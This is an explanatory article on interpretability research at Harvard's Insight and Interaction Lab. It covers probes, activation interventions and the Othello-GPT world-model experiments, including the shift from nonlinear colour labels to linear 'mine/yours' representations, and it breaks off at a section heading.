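# Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab: research on world models and user models inside language models

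## The lab and the methods it uses

The Insight and Interaction Lab, led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, is a computer science research group at Harvard University that studies what neural networks represent internally and how to show it to people. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps that use numbers called weights. The weights are learned from data, not set by a programmer, so reading the program does not reveal what a given step is for. Research that tries to find out is called interpretability. The lab is best known for three projects. Othello-GPT is a small network that the lab trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it turned out to keep an internal record of the board. Inference-time intervention is a method for shifting a language model toward truthful answers while it writes them. TalkTuner is a prototype chatbot with a dashboard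 that displays the model's assumptions about its user, such as age or gender.

### People and history

The lab belongs to Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). Harvard SEAS's *Research* page for human-computer interaction lists it beside the groups of Elena Glassman and Krzysztof Gajos, and its leaders came to neural networks from design and data visualization. Viégas trained first in design and Wattenberg in mathematics. According to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, they began working together in 2003. They led IBM's Visual Communication Lab, which built the public charting site Many Eyes, then founded a visualization studio, Flowing Media, and then moved to Google and co-founded the People + AI Research group (PAIR). Wattenberg joined Harvard in fall 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022. Both still have ties to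 Google, which makes chatbots of the kind the lab studies. Wattenberg describes himself as a part-time member of PAIR, now part of Google DeepMind, and Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* page lists her as a Principal Scientist at Google.

Students and postdoctoral fellows have done much of the work. Kenneth Li is first author of the Othello-GPT paper and joint first author, with Oam Patel, of the inference-time intervention paper. He finished his doctorate in May 2025 under Wattenberg, Viégas and the Harvard visualization researcher Hanspeter Pfister. In his dissertation, *Mechanistic Control of Language Models* (2025), Li argued that even a very incomplete understanding of a model's inner workings can help researchers control it. David Bau, another Othello-GPT author, was a postdoctoral fellow with Wattenberg in 2021 and 2022 and now runs his own group at Northeastern University. Yida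 Chen, who came to the lab from Bucknell University as a doctoral student, is first author of the TalkTuner paper. Catherine Yeh, a doctoral student in the lab since 2022, also worked on TalkTuner, but most of her projects are visual tools, including AttentionViz, for looking inside transformers, and *Story Ribbons* (2025), which uses language models to help draw the storylines of narratives.

Andrew Lee has been a postdoctoral fellow with Wattenberg and Viégas since September 2024. While finishing his doctorate at the University of Michigan, he wrote a paper on Othello-GPT with Wattenberg and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. In *Publications*, Lee lists three 2026 papers that he wrote with one or both of the lab's leaders. One returns to Othello-GPT to look for structure that earlier methods missed. Another breaks down the matching step inside attention heads, which the next part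 explains. The third, written with a larger group of co-authors, maps the concepts in DINO, a vision network. The lab is also active in visualization. Shivam Raval, a final-year doctoral student in the lab who also worked on TalkTuner, is one of the organizers of the workshop for visualization researchers proposed in *AI Agents and the Future of VIS* (2026).

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. In Othello-GPT, each token is a move, such as D3. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which does more arithmetic on them. The list that one layer computes for one token is called an activation. Othello-GPT has eight layers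 and its activations are 512 numbers long; the models behind commercial chatbots are far larger.

A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an output and adds it on, so that each token has a running total that grows from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If **h** is the stream for one token before a layer, and **a** and **m** are the outputs of the layer's two parts, then the stream after the layer is

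**h** + **a** + **m**

After the last layer, the network converts the final stream into one score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, information that an early layer writes there can stay until a much later layer uses it. This makes the stream a natural place to look for what the network has computed so far.

The **a** in the sum comes from attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query vector, which describes what to look for. It also computes a key vector, which works as a label, for that token and each one before it. The head multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. Where the total is high, it copies a lot from that token into the current one. In "Marie lost her keys", a head could link "her"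 back to "Marie". A layer has many heads working side by side, and the output of each head is an activation that researchers can record or change. The other part of the layer, the **m**, works on each token separately.

A high attention score can come from several properties at once, so it is hard to tell from the score what a head matches on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), by Lee, Yonatan Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg, presents a method for isolating one property's contribution to the score and finding the directions that represent that property in the query and key.

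### Reading activations with a probe

An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. To find out whether it contains a particular piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict that information from the activation.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents that a text is French. They run many French and English texts through it, store the activation at one layer for each text, and label it with the text's language. They keep the network's weights fixed and train only the probe on part of the collection, then measure its accuracy on texts that were not used in training. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the probe classifies the text as French.

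With activations of only two numbers, the whole procedure fits on paper. Let a French text give the activation (2, 1) and an English text give (1, 2), and let the probe start with the weights (0, 0). Both texts then score 0, which the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts to a probability of 0.5. Training moves the weights toward the activations that should score higher and away from those that should score lower, in proportion to the error. Here the error is 0.5 each way, so one step of size 1 gives

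0.5 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, −0.5)

Further training steps scale up the weights in the same proportion, for example to (2, −2). The French text now scores 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, which gives it a probability of about 0.88 of being French, and the English text scores −2, which gives it about 0.12. A new text with the activation (3, 2.5) scores 1, so the probe classes it as French with a probability of 0.73. On a graph, the weights form an arrow pointing down and to the right, and the score measures how far along that arrow an activation lies. This is what researchers mean when they say that a property corresponds to a direction.

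High probe accuracy alone doesn't show much about what a network has learned, partly because the probe may have learned the distinction on its own. Even an untrained transformer with random weights produces different activations for "le" and "the", so a probe with enough examples can learn which activations go with French words and beat chance. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network and use its accuracy as the baseline. If the probe reaches 95% on the trained network and 93% on the untrained one (invented figures), training has added almost nothing relevant. A gap of thirty points would suggest that training added much more.

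Even when the gap is large, a harder problem remains, because a probe finds only a correlation. The property can be recovered from the activation, but the network may not use it. In the two-number example, suppose the next layer receives only the sum of the two numbers, which is 3 for both the French and the English text. The probe separates the languages perfectly, but language has no effect on what the network does next.

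### Testing causes with an intervention

The remedy is to change the activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes as predicted. This is an intervention. The simplest version takes the probe's weights **w**, scales them to length 1, and adds some multiple α of them to the activation:

new **h** = **h** + α **w** / ‖**w**‖

In the example, the English text's activation is (1, 2), and the probe's weights (2, −2), scaled to length 1, are about (0.71, −0.71). With α at about 1.41, the intervention adds (1, −1), which gives (2, 1), the activation of the French text. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers, the sum is still 3 and nothing changes, so the researchers conclude that the network does not use what the probe found. If the next layer uses the difference between the numbers, that difference changes from −1 to 1, and the network should start to treat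 the English text as French.

The prediction has to be specific, because any large enough change to an activation will alter the output somehow. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) ran a careful test of this kind in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They used the rules to work out which moves would be legal if one square of the board were different. Then they altered Othello-GPT's activations to encode that change, and counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. For comparison, they left the activations unchanged (a null intervention) and counted the errors of the original predictions against the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the real interventions brought the errors close to zero. The researchers tried ten values of the intervention strength α on each position, from 0.25 to 2.5, so this result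 describes the method at a well-chosen strength, and a single fixed strength might do worse.

Chen's work on geography went through the same two stages. Other researchers had found that a language model's activations correlate strongly with the locations and dates of things mentioned in a text, but not whether the model used this information. Chen reports that editing the spatial part of the activations improved a model's performance on a simple spatial task, which is some evidence that the model uses the spatial information, though only for that task.

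A successful intervention shows that pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its output. Some doubt remains about whether the model ordinarily uses that direction, because the push may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. The evidence is stronger when small pushes work and when several different pushes have the effects the researchers predicted.

Steering uses the same operation for a practical purpose. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance by making its answers more truthful. They judge the result by that behaviour, so a steering method can be useful even when nobody is sure why it works.

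### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and added directions both rest on the assumption that the network stores information in a form that weighted sums can pick up. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally do this by encoding features as directions in activation space, the space in which every possible activation is a point. Lee and colleagues cite evidence for it from work on sentiment, toxicity, a chatbot's refusals and the attributes of its users.

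A network doesn't have to store information in a form that a linear probe can read. Suppose four kinds of text produce the activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the property of interest holds only for the last two, where the signs differ. No linear probe can detect it. Whatever the weights, the first two activations get opposite scores, and so do the last two. A constant added to every score would have to be negative to keep the first pair below zero and positive to lift the last pair above it. A probe that can multiply the two numbers together can detect the property. So when a linear probe fails, the information may be absent or it may be present in another form, and researchers who draw the wrong conclusion can be misled for some time.

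The hypothesis also has critics who accept most of the evidence for it, including the lab's own leaders, Wattenberg and Viégas. Separate directions can represent "black" and "square D3" but do not by themselves specify that the black piece is on D3 and the white one on E3. Lee and colleagues take up this objection from Wattenberg and Viégas's 2024 paper and suggest that the directions linear probes find may be projections of a more structured representation. Their evidence comes from a single small network trained on a board game with very regular structure, and they raise the idea as a question about larger models.

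All three of the lab's best-known projects apply these tools. The Othello-GPT researchers probed for the state of the board and then intervened on the model's representation of it. Inference-time intervention uses probes to choose which attention heads to shift, and in which direction, to make the model's answers more truthful. TalkTuner shows the probe's readings on the screen and lets the user steer the model.

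## How Othello-GPT was found to hold a board

Researchers disagree about what a language model learns from predicting the next token. Some argue that it can only collect surface statistics about which words tend to follow which. Others think it may come to represent the process that produced the text. This is hard to settle with ordinary language, because nobody can write down the whole process behind a paragraph of English and check a network's activations against it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and five co-authors, including Viégas and Wattenberg, studied the question with a board game, whose moves come from a process short enough to program.

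*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Li's essay for general readers in The Gradient, explains the experiment's design with a parable that Wattenberg came up with. Two friends play Othello and call out each move. A crow outside the window cannot see the board, but after many visits it starts calling out moves that are almost always legal. The friends can't tell how the crow does it until one of them finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The crow stands for the network, and the seeds stand for an internal representation of the board. The experiment uses probes to look for that representation and an intervention to change it.

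### Why Othello suits the test

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

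Whether a move is legal depends on the current board, which a list of moves does not show. The entry D3 records that a disc was placed on D3, but not which other discs the move turned over. A reader has to replay the game to find the colour of every disc. A network that predicts legal moves must either do something equivalent or find a shortcut.

A model can't realistically rely on memorizing games. Othello is simpler than chess, but its game tree still has something like 10^58 branches, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Othello is also convenient for researchers because a short program can replay any list of moves and print the true board, which provides exact labels for training probes and correct answers for judging interventions.

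### Training data and legal moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and about 25 million weights in all. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, since the four middle squares are full from the start. Training only adjusted the weights to make the actual next move in each list of moves more probable. Unlike AlphaGo and other programs that play to win, Othello-GPT did not have the board or the rules built in.

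The researchers trained separate copies of the model on two sets of games. The synthetic set holds 20 million games in which a program chose uniformly at random among the legal moves. The best possible predictor of these games gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none, so knowing strategy doesn't help. The championship set is much smaller and holds real games between strong players trying to win.

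To see whether the networks had learned the rules, the researchers gave them partial games and checked whether the move with the highest probability was legal. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17%, and an untrained copy 93.29%. The championship version had far fewer games to learn from, and strong players avoid most of the legal moves in a position, so their games probably show the rules less clearly.

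These rates count only the network's first choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the synthetic version gives to three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that traps nothing, and a move that only the other player could make. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. If the network sampled its moves from its own probabilities, it would break the rules about one time in fourteen at that point. So the network follows the rules closely, but less closely than the 0.01% figure suggests.

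The researchers also tested directly for memorization. Black has four possible first moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. They generated another 20 million games, none of which began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. They trained a new copy of the network on these games and tested it on games that did begin with C5, where its error rate was 0.02%. The network had seen none of the test games, so it could not have memorized them.

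That result does not rule out other shortcuts. A network might learn many statistical regularities about move names that carry over to unseen games, without any record of the board. The researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether Othello-GPT was doing this or tracking the board, so they looked at its activations.

### Probing for the board

Li and his co-authors trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the activation at one layer. They began with linear probes, whose error never fell below 20% at any layer. The error was lower than that of linear probes on an untrained copy of the network, but still high given that the trained network's top prediction was almost always a legal move.

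They then tried probes with two layers. These compute weighted sums, set the negative ones to zero, and take weighted sums of the results. The extra step lets them detect patterns that a linear probe misses. Their error fell as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for two-layer probes on an untrained copy of the model.

Probes can read about three-quarters of the board from an untrained network, probably because the occupied squares can be worked out from the move list. Every square in the list has a disc on it, and every other square is empty, apart from the middle four. Only the colours require replaying the game. Averaged over a whole game, a little more than half of the squares are full, so someone who knew which ones they were and guessed each colour at random would be wrong on a little over a quarter of the board. That is close to the 26.2% error of the probes on the untrained network.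 Those probes may not reach that figure in exactly this way, but the comparison indicates that the colours are the hard part. By the same reckoning, a linear probe with a 20% error does only somewhat better than chance on the colours, while a two-layer probe with a 1.7% error gets nearly all of them right.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) generalizes this reasoning. He argues that researchers should compare a probe's score with a floor, set by how well simple parts of the input predict the same thing, and a ceiling, set by how well the full input can predict it. In Othello the ceiling is a perfect score, because the full list of moves determines the board.

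The researchers repeated the training 100 times with different random starting points, and the error rates varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so chance does not explain the differences between the probes.

The researchers found that probes of moderate size were less reliable at reading a square just after its disc changed colour, improved over the next moves, and became less reliable again much later. They took this as a sign that the network needs time to register a change and later forgets some of what it registered. They also treated the weights of each square's probe as a point in space, reduced the 64 points to three dimensions to draw them, and joined the points of neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the result resembled a bent sheet with the board's grid on it, which Li compares to a cloth draped over a ball. No such shape appeared for the untrained network.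 The picture is suggestive, since nothing in the training data stated which squares were neighbours, but it doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) ran the task on seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, with more extensive probing. They concluded that the models learned both the moves and the board.

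*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states an objection to the two-layer probes, which is that the probe may have worked out the board instead of the network. A probe that can combine numbers freely might take a well-organized record of the moves and replay part of the game itself. The untrained baseline answers part of this objection, because the same type of probe failed there, but training might have organized the record of moves in a way that made replaying easier. The objection became much weaker when *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board if the squares are labeled differently. In 2022, however, only two-layer probes had worked for Li and his co-authors, and their main answer to the objection was an intervention.

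### Changing the board inside the network

The researchers planned to change one square in the network's internal board partway through a computation and see whether the network's predictions then fitted the altered position. With a two-layer probe, the change that turns a disc from white to black depends on the rest of the activation, so they could not add a single fixed direction to the activation and instead found the change step by step.

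They ran a partial game through the network as far as a chosen layer and took the activation at the last token, the one from which the network predicts the next move. The two-layer probes converted this activation, **h**, into probabilities for the state of each square, p(**h**). The researchers then wrote down a target board, B′, which was the same as the real one except for one square. To measure how far the probes' reading was from the target, they used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the desired state. If the probe gives a probability of 0.02 to "black" on a square that should become black, the loss is about 3.9. If it gives 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. They updated the activation with the rule

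**h**′ = **h** − α ∂L(p(**h**), B′) / ∂**h**

where L is the loss and α sets the size of the step. The fraction is the gradient. It is a list of 512 numbers, one for each number in the activation, and each one measures how quickly the loss rises when that number rises. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient lowers the loss. After several such steps, the probes read the target board from the activation. This reverses the training of a probe, since here the probe stayed fixed and the activation changed.

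The formula has no term for legal moves. The researchers changed the activation only until the probes decoded a different board, then let the rest of the network compute its prediction as usual. If the board existed only in the probes, there would be no reason for the later layers to predict moves that are legal on the new board.

A single edit was not enough, because the activations of earlier tokens still described the original game, and attention heads in the next layer copied some of that information into the edited token. In one case the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and at layer 6 the probes again showed its old colour. So they repeated the edit after each subsequent layer, up to the last. After the later edits in the C4 case, the network stopped restoring the old colour.

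The result also depended on which layer was edited first, and starting near the middle worked best, at layer 5 in one version of the paper. The early layers have not yet formed a reliable board, so an edit there relies on a poor reading and can do damage. If the edits begin only at the last layers, the probes detect the new board, but too few layers remain for the network to work out which moves are legal on it.

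Because one activation encodes the whole board, editing one square might disturb others. The researchers therefore tried adding a term to the loss that penalized changes to squares that should have stayed the same. As they varied its weight from 0 to 0.9, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with no clear pattern. The error was 0.22 with no penalty, so the extra term did not clearly help.

### One flipped disc

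A position from the start of a game shows what a successful edit should do. Suppose the first two moves are E3 and D3, with letters for columns and numbers for rows. Black now has discs on E3, E4 and E5, and white has discs on D3, D4 and D5. Black moves next and can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. C4 is legal because it traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4.

Suppose the researchers edit the activation until the probes classify D4 as black. On this new board, C4 is no longer legal because it traps nothing. D2 becomes legal because it traps the white disc on D3 against the new black disc on D4, and D6 becomes legal because it traps the white disc on D5 from the other side. Black's legal moves are now C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6. If the network uses its internal board, the probability it gives C4 should drop to nearly zero, and the probabilities of D2 and D6 should rise.

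To score such cases, the researchers counted a square as a predicted move if its probability was above 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. With six legal moves, the threshold is 1/12, or about 0.083. The error is the number of illegal squares predicted plus the number of legal squares missed. In the example, an unedited network would still predict the original five moves, wrongly including C4 and missing D2 and D6, for an error of 3. The researchers used this null intervention as the baseline.

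They ran 1,000 "natural" cases, in which the edited board could arise in a real game. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, or about one wrong square in every eight positions, compared with 2.68 for the null intervention.

The second set of 1,000 cases was more demanding because it used unnatural boards, which no legal sequence of moves can produce. A board whose discs form two disconnected blocks is one example. The board with the flipped D4 is another, because white's move to D3 always turns D4 white. A network that had stored only facts about sequences of moves would have no information about such boards. The average error on these cases was 0.06, compared with 2.59 for the null intervention.

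Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures, 0.22 and 0.18 against baselines of 2.23 and 1.76, but reaches the same conclusion. In that version, the team also tried edits guided by linear probes, which produced more errors than making no edit. At the time, this seemed to confirm that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

These results are much stronger evidence than the probe scores. The researchers chose the new board, the rules of Othello determined which moves should follow from it, and the network's predictions matched in nearly every case, even on boards that cannot occur. The edits were heavy, rewriting the activation at several layers in a row, but they replaced one set of legal moves with another, with an average error of less than one square, rather than merely disrupting the predictions. Whether such a board counts as a world model is a separate dispute about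 what the term should require.

### Latent saliency maps

Once they could change any square at will, the researchers used the same operation to explain individual predictions. To find out how much a square contributes to a predicted move, they recorded the probability of the move, flipped the disc on that square inside the network, and recorded the probability again. The difference is the square's saliency:

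saliency of square s = (probability of the move) − (probability of the move with s flipped)

In an example from The Gradient, the network predicts a move to D6. To find the saliency of D4, which holds a white disc, the researchers ran the network once normally and once with D4 changed to black, then subtracted the second probability of D6 from the first. They repeated this for every occupied square and coloured the board by the results, with red for high and blue for low, to map what the prediction depended on. Saliency maps usually colour the parts of a network's input, but Othello-GPT never receives a board as input, so the researchers called theirs latent saliency maps, after the hidden, or latent, activations they come from.

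The position after E3 and D3 shows what a saliency map should look like for a network that predicts legal moves perfectly. C4 is one of five legal moves, so its probability is 1/5. Flipping D4 to black makes C4 illegal, which lowers its probability to 0 and gives D4 a saliency of 0.2. Flipping E4 to white also makes C4 illegal, because the line no longer ends in a black disc, so E4 has a saliency of 0.2 too. Flipping E3 leaves C4 legal but opens one more move elsewhere, so the probability of C4 falls only to 1/6 and E3 has a saliency of about 0.03. The map would therefore highlight D4, the trapped disc, and E4, the disc at the far end of the line.

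In the maps for the synthetic version, the squares that made the predicted move legal had high values, and other squares almost always had lower ones. An experienced Othello player who knew nothing about the network's training could probably guess from the maps that its goal was to make legal moves. Li suggests that even someone who had never played might be able to infer the rule for legal moves.

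The method misses some discs that matter, because it flips only one at a time. In the same position, black can play C5 for two reasons. The move traps D5 against E5 along the row, and it traps D4 against E3 along a diagonal. Flipping any one of these four discs leaves the other line intact, so C5 stays legal and none of the four gets a high value. When a move traps several discs in a single line, only the one next to the new disc gets a high value, because if one further along changes colour, it becomes the end of a shorter line and the move stays legal. The researchers noted both effects and left recovering the full rule to later work.

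The championship network's maps were more complicated. The squares that made a move legal usually had high values, but so did many others across the board. That makes sense for a network trained on the games of strong players, who consider much more than which discs a move will flip. Nobody can list exactly which squares should matter to a strong move, so these maps can't be checked the way the synthetic ones can. Still, the maps differ clearly between two networks of the same design, one trained on random legal play and the other on games that people were trying to win.

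## Why the board looked nonlinear and then turned out to be linear

In the 2022 experiments, linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong at every layer, while two-layer probes got nearly all of them right. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Emergent World Representations* that if Othello-GPT represented the board at all, the representation did not have a simple linear form. If so, researchers who rely on linear probes could miss a detailed record of the board that a transformer had built and was using to choose moves.

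In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts a disagreement between Wattenberg and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Wattenberg thought the network's representation of the board really was nonlinear. Olah predicted that it was linear and that the two-layer probe was doing some computing of its own on top of it. Nanda then spent about 20 hours on the question, most of them in one weekend, and found that Olah was right.

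### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda began with individual neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the player about to move has E2 and the opponent has D1.

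Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They applied the same kind of linear probe to the network that Li's team had trained on random games, but had it classify each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player who moves next.

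Across 1,000 games the probes had not seen, accuracy with the colour labels stayed at about 75% in nearly every layer. With the new labels it started at 90.9% and reached 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best two-layer colour probe. Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

The two papers report slightly different results for linear colour probes. Li's team reported error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, or accuracies of about 77% to 80%, while the later paper reported at most 75% accuracy. This may be because the teams trained their probes separately and tested them on different samples of games. The difference is small compared with the rise to 99.6%.

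### Why a weighted sum cannot find the colour

A little algebra explains the failure of the colour probes. Let *t* be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Let *m* be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player who moves next and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The colour of the disc is then the product *t* × *m*, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

| Next to move | Disc belongs to | *t* | *m* | *t* × *m* | Colour |
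|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

If the activation stores *t* and *m* along two separate directions, no linear probe can recover colour from them, because colour depends on whether their signs agree. Such a probe would need a score *at* + *bm* + *k* that is positive for black and negative for white. But the scores of the two black rows add up to 2*k*, and so do those of the two white rows, so *k* would have to be both positive and negative.

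Training doesn't find useful weights for *t* and *m* either. If the four cases are equally common, *t* and *m* both average zero for black discs and for white discs, so a linear probe gains nothing by weighting them. The probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. If it guesses the colours, it gets a little under three-quarters of the board right, close to the 75% that the researchers measured. The measured accuracy may be slightly higher because the probe can use whose turn it is. A player who has just moved has also just turned over some discs, and so tends to own more than half of those on the board. When white moves next, any given disc is therefore slightly more likely to be black.

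A two-layer probe has no such difficulty, because it can set negative sums to zero before adding them up. One solution is

score = max(0, *t* + *m*) + max(0, −*t* − *m*) − 1

When *t* and *m* are both +1, the first term is 2 and the second is 0, so the score is 1. When both are −1, the terms swap and the score is again 1. When the signs differ, both terms are 0 and the score is −1. The probe computes the colour from two facts that the network stores separately.

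Nanda suspected that the 2022 probes had learned something like this. As evidence, he found that linear probes predict colour almost perfectly when trained on only the odd moves or only the even ones, because *t* is then fixed and the colour is simply *m* or −*m*. These probes also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once he reversed their output. The sceptics were therefore right that the two-layer probe was doing some of the computation itself, but that computation was one multiplication per square, far simpler than replaying the game.

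The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than "black" and "white". If every disc on a board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves with one set of weights, so it can use one rule in terms of mine and yours instead of separate rules for black and white.

The network could still hold a second copy of the board elsewhere in its activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for one. A linear probe after layer 5 read the board with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a copy in some form that linear probes cannot read.

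### Steering by adding a vector

To change one square in the model's representation of the board, Li's team had adjusted the activation in many small steps, following the gradient of the two-layer probe. With a linear representation, adding the linear probe's direction for the desired state is enough. Adding the "mine" direction for D4 turns an opponent's disc there into the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction removes the disc.

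Nanda and colleagues tested vector addition on the kind of 1,000-case test that Li's team had used, and counted errors the same way. Flipping a disc by vector addition left an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. The simpler method did about as well as the gradient method, and it leaves much less room for the editing procedure itself to create the effect. They also tried erasing discs, which Li's team had not done. Vector addition left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no intervention.

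They made the addition at every layer because, as in the 2022 experiments, editing too few layers did not change the predictions enough. One reason is that old information stays in the network. The network may also partly repair its own computation after a disturbance, which researchers have observed in language models and call the Hydra effect.

### How the network works out the board

Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's score, with **w** as the probe's direction, splits into one contribution from each component:

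**w** · (**a**₁ + **m**₁ + **a**₂ + …) = **w** · **a**₁ + **w** · **m**₁ + **w** · **a**₂ + …

The researchers can then see which component supplied the information. A two-layer probe does not allow this because its output does not split up in the same way.

Empty squares were the easiest to trace, because the list of moves includes every square that has been filled. The attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves into the current token. To check that the "empty" directions come from this copying, the researchers compared the vector these heads write for each move with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite ways. The "empty" direction is therefore close to the reverse of "this move has been played". Consistent with this, the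 probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from full ones rose from 76.8% just before the first layer's attention heads to 98.9% just after them.

Other heads help explain where "mine" and "yours" come from. Some attend only to moves by the player who is about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves, so their attention alternates along the list of moves. This pattern identifies who placed each disc, but not who owns it now, because later moves may have flipped it.

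The researchers also found directions for discs that the latest move had flipped. Since few discs flip on any one move, they scored these probes by F1, which penalizes both missed flips and false alarms. The best layer scored 97 out of 100. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped and checked whether the network predicted moves as if it had not. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, a much weaker effect than editing the board directly.

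It isn't clear how the network uses this information. A simple program would keep the previous board and update it with the flips from each move. Othello-GPT can't do this one move at a time, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues treat the flipped directions as a clue to a method they had not yet worked out. They also found that late in the game the network often settles on the legal moves before its board is complete, which raises the question of how much it depends on the board.

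### The same result in other networks

Three other Harvard researchers, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, reached the same conclusion in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They ran their own experiments on Othello networks of several sizes, but they cite Nanda's write-up, so the idea was not entirely independent. In an eight-layer network, linear probes for "black" and "white" were 74.9% to 75.8% accurate, while the accuracy of probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones.

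The researchers edited the network's representation of the board at one layer at a time and compared its predictions with those it made on a game that really had the altered board. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect at the last two layers, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. The researchers suggest that the network has finished using the board by then.

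Linear probes also found the board in smaller networks, at every size tested, but only the deeper networks used it to choose moves. The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board in one-layer networks nearly as well as in the first layer of the large one, but editing that board did not change the predicted moves as it should. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

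### What the disagreement was about

Li's team claimed that Othello-GPT represents the board, that the representation affects its moves, and that it is nonlinear. Nanda's team accepted the first two claims and strengthened the evidence for them. On the third, they wrote that their results did not contradict the earlier ones, meaning that the two teams had measured different properties. The network's activations encode whether a piece is black or white nonlinearly, which the later paper reproduced, but they encode linearly whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so neither contains more information about the board.

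Li's team measured correctly in 2022 but drew the wrong conclusion about how the network stores its board. The failed linear probes showed only that the network did not represent one set of labels linearly. Wattenberg, who had expected the board representation to be nonlinear, co-wrote both papers.

The 2023 paper describes the mistake as projecting human preconceptions onto the model. Li's team used black and white because those are the obvious categories to a person looking at a board, and nothing in the probe scores pointed to a better choice. The clue came from examining the network's neurons, though training separate probes on odd and even moves would also have revealed the mistake. This suggests checking whether a feature combines two simpler features that the network keeps separate before concluding that it is nonlinear.

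If researchers may relabel a feature until a linear probe succeeds, the linear representation hypothesis becomes hard to refute. In an example Wattenberg contributed to the paper, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and the value of one neuron is the square of the distance between them. The neuron could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. The case for the new labels in Othello is stronger than in this example, because they follow from the symmetry of the rules and because adding the directions changed the predicted moves as the rules required. Olah had also made his prediction before anyone found the linear board.

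### Features that need more than one direction

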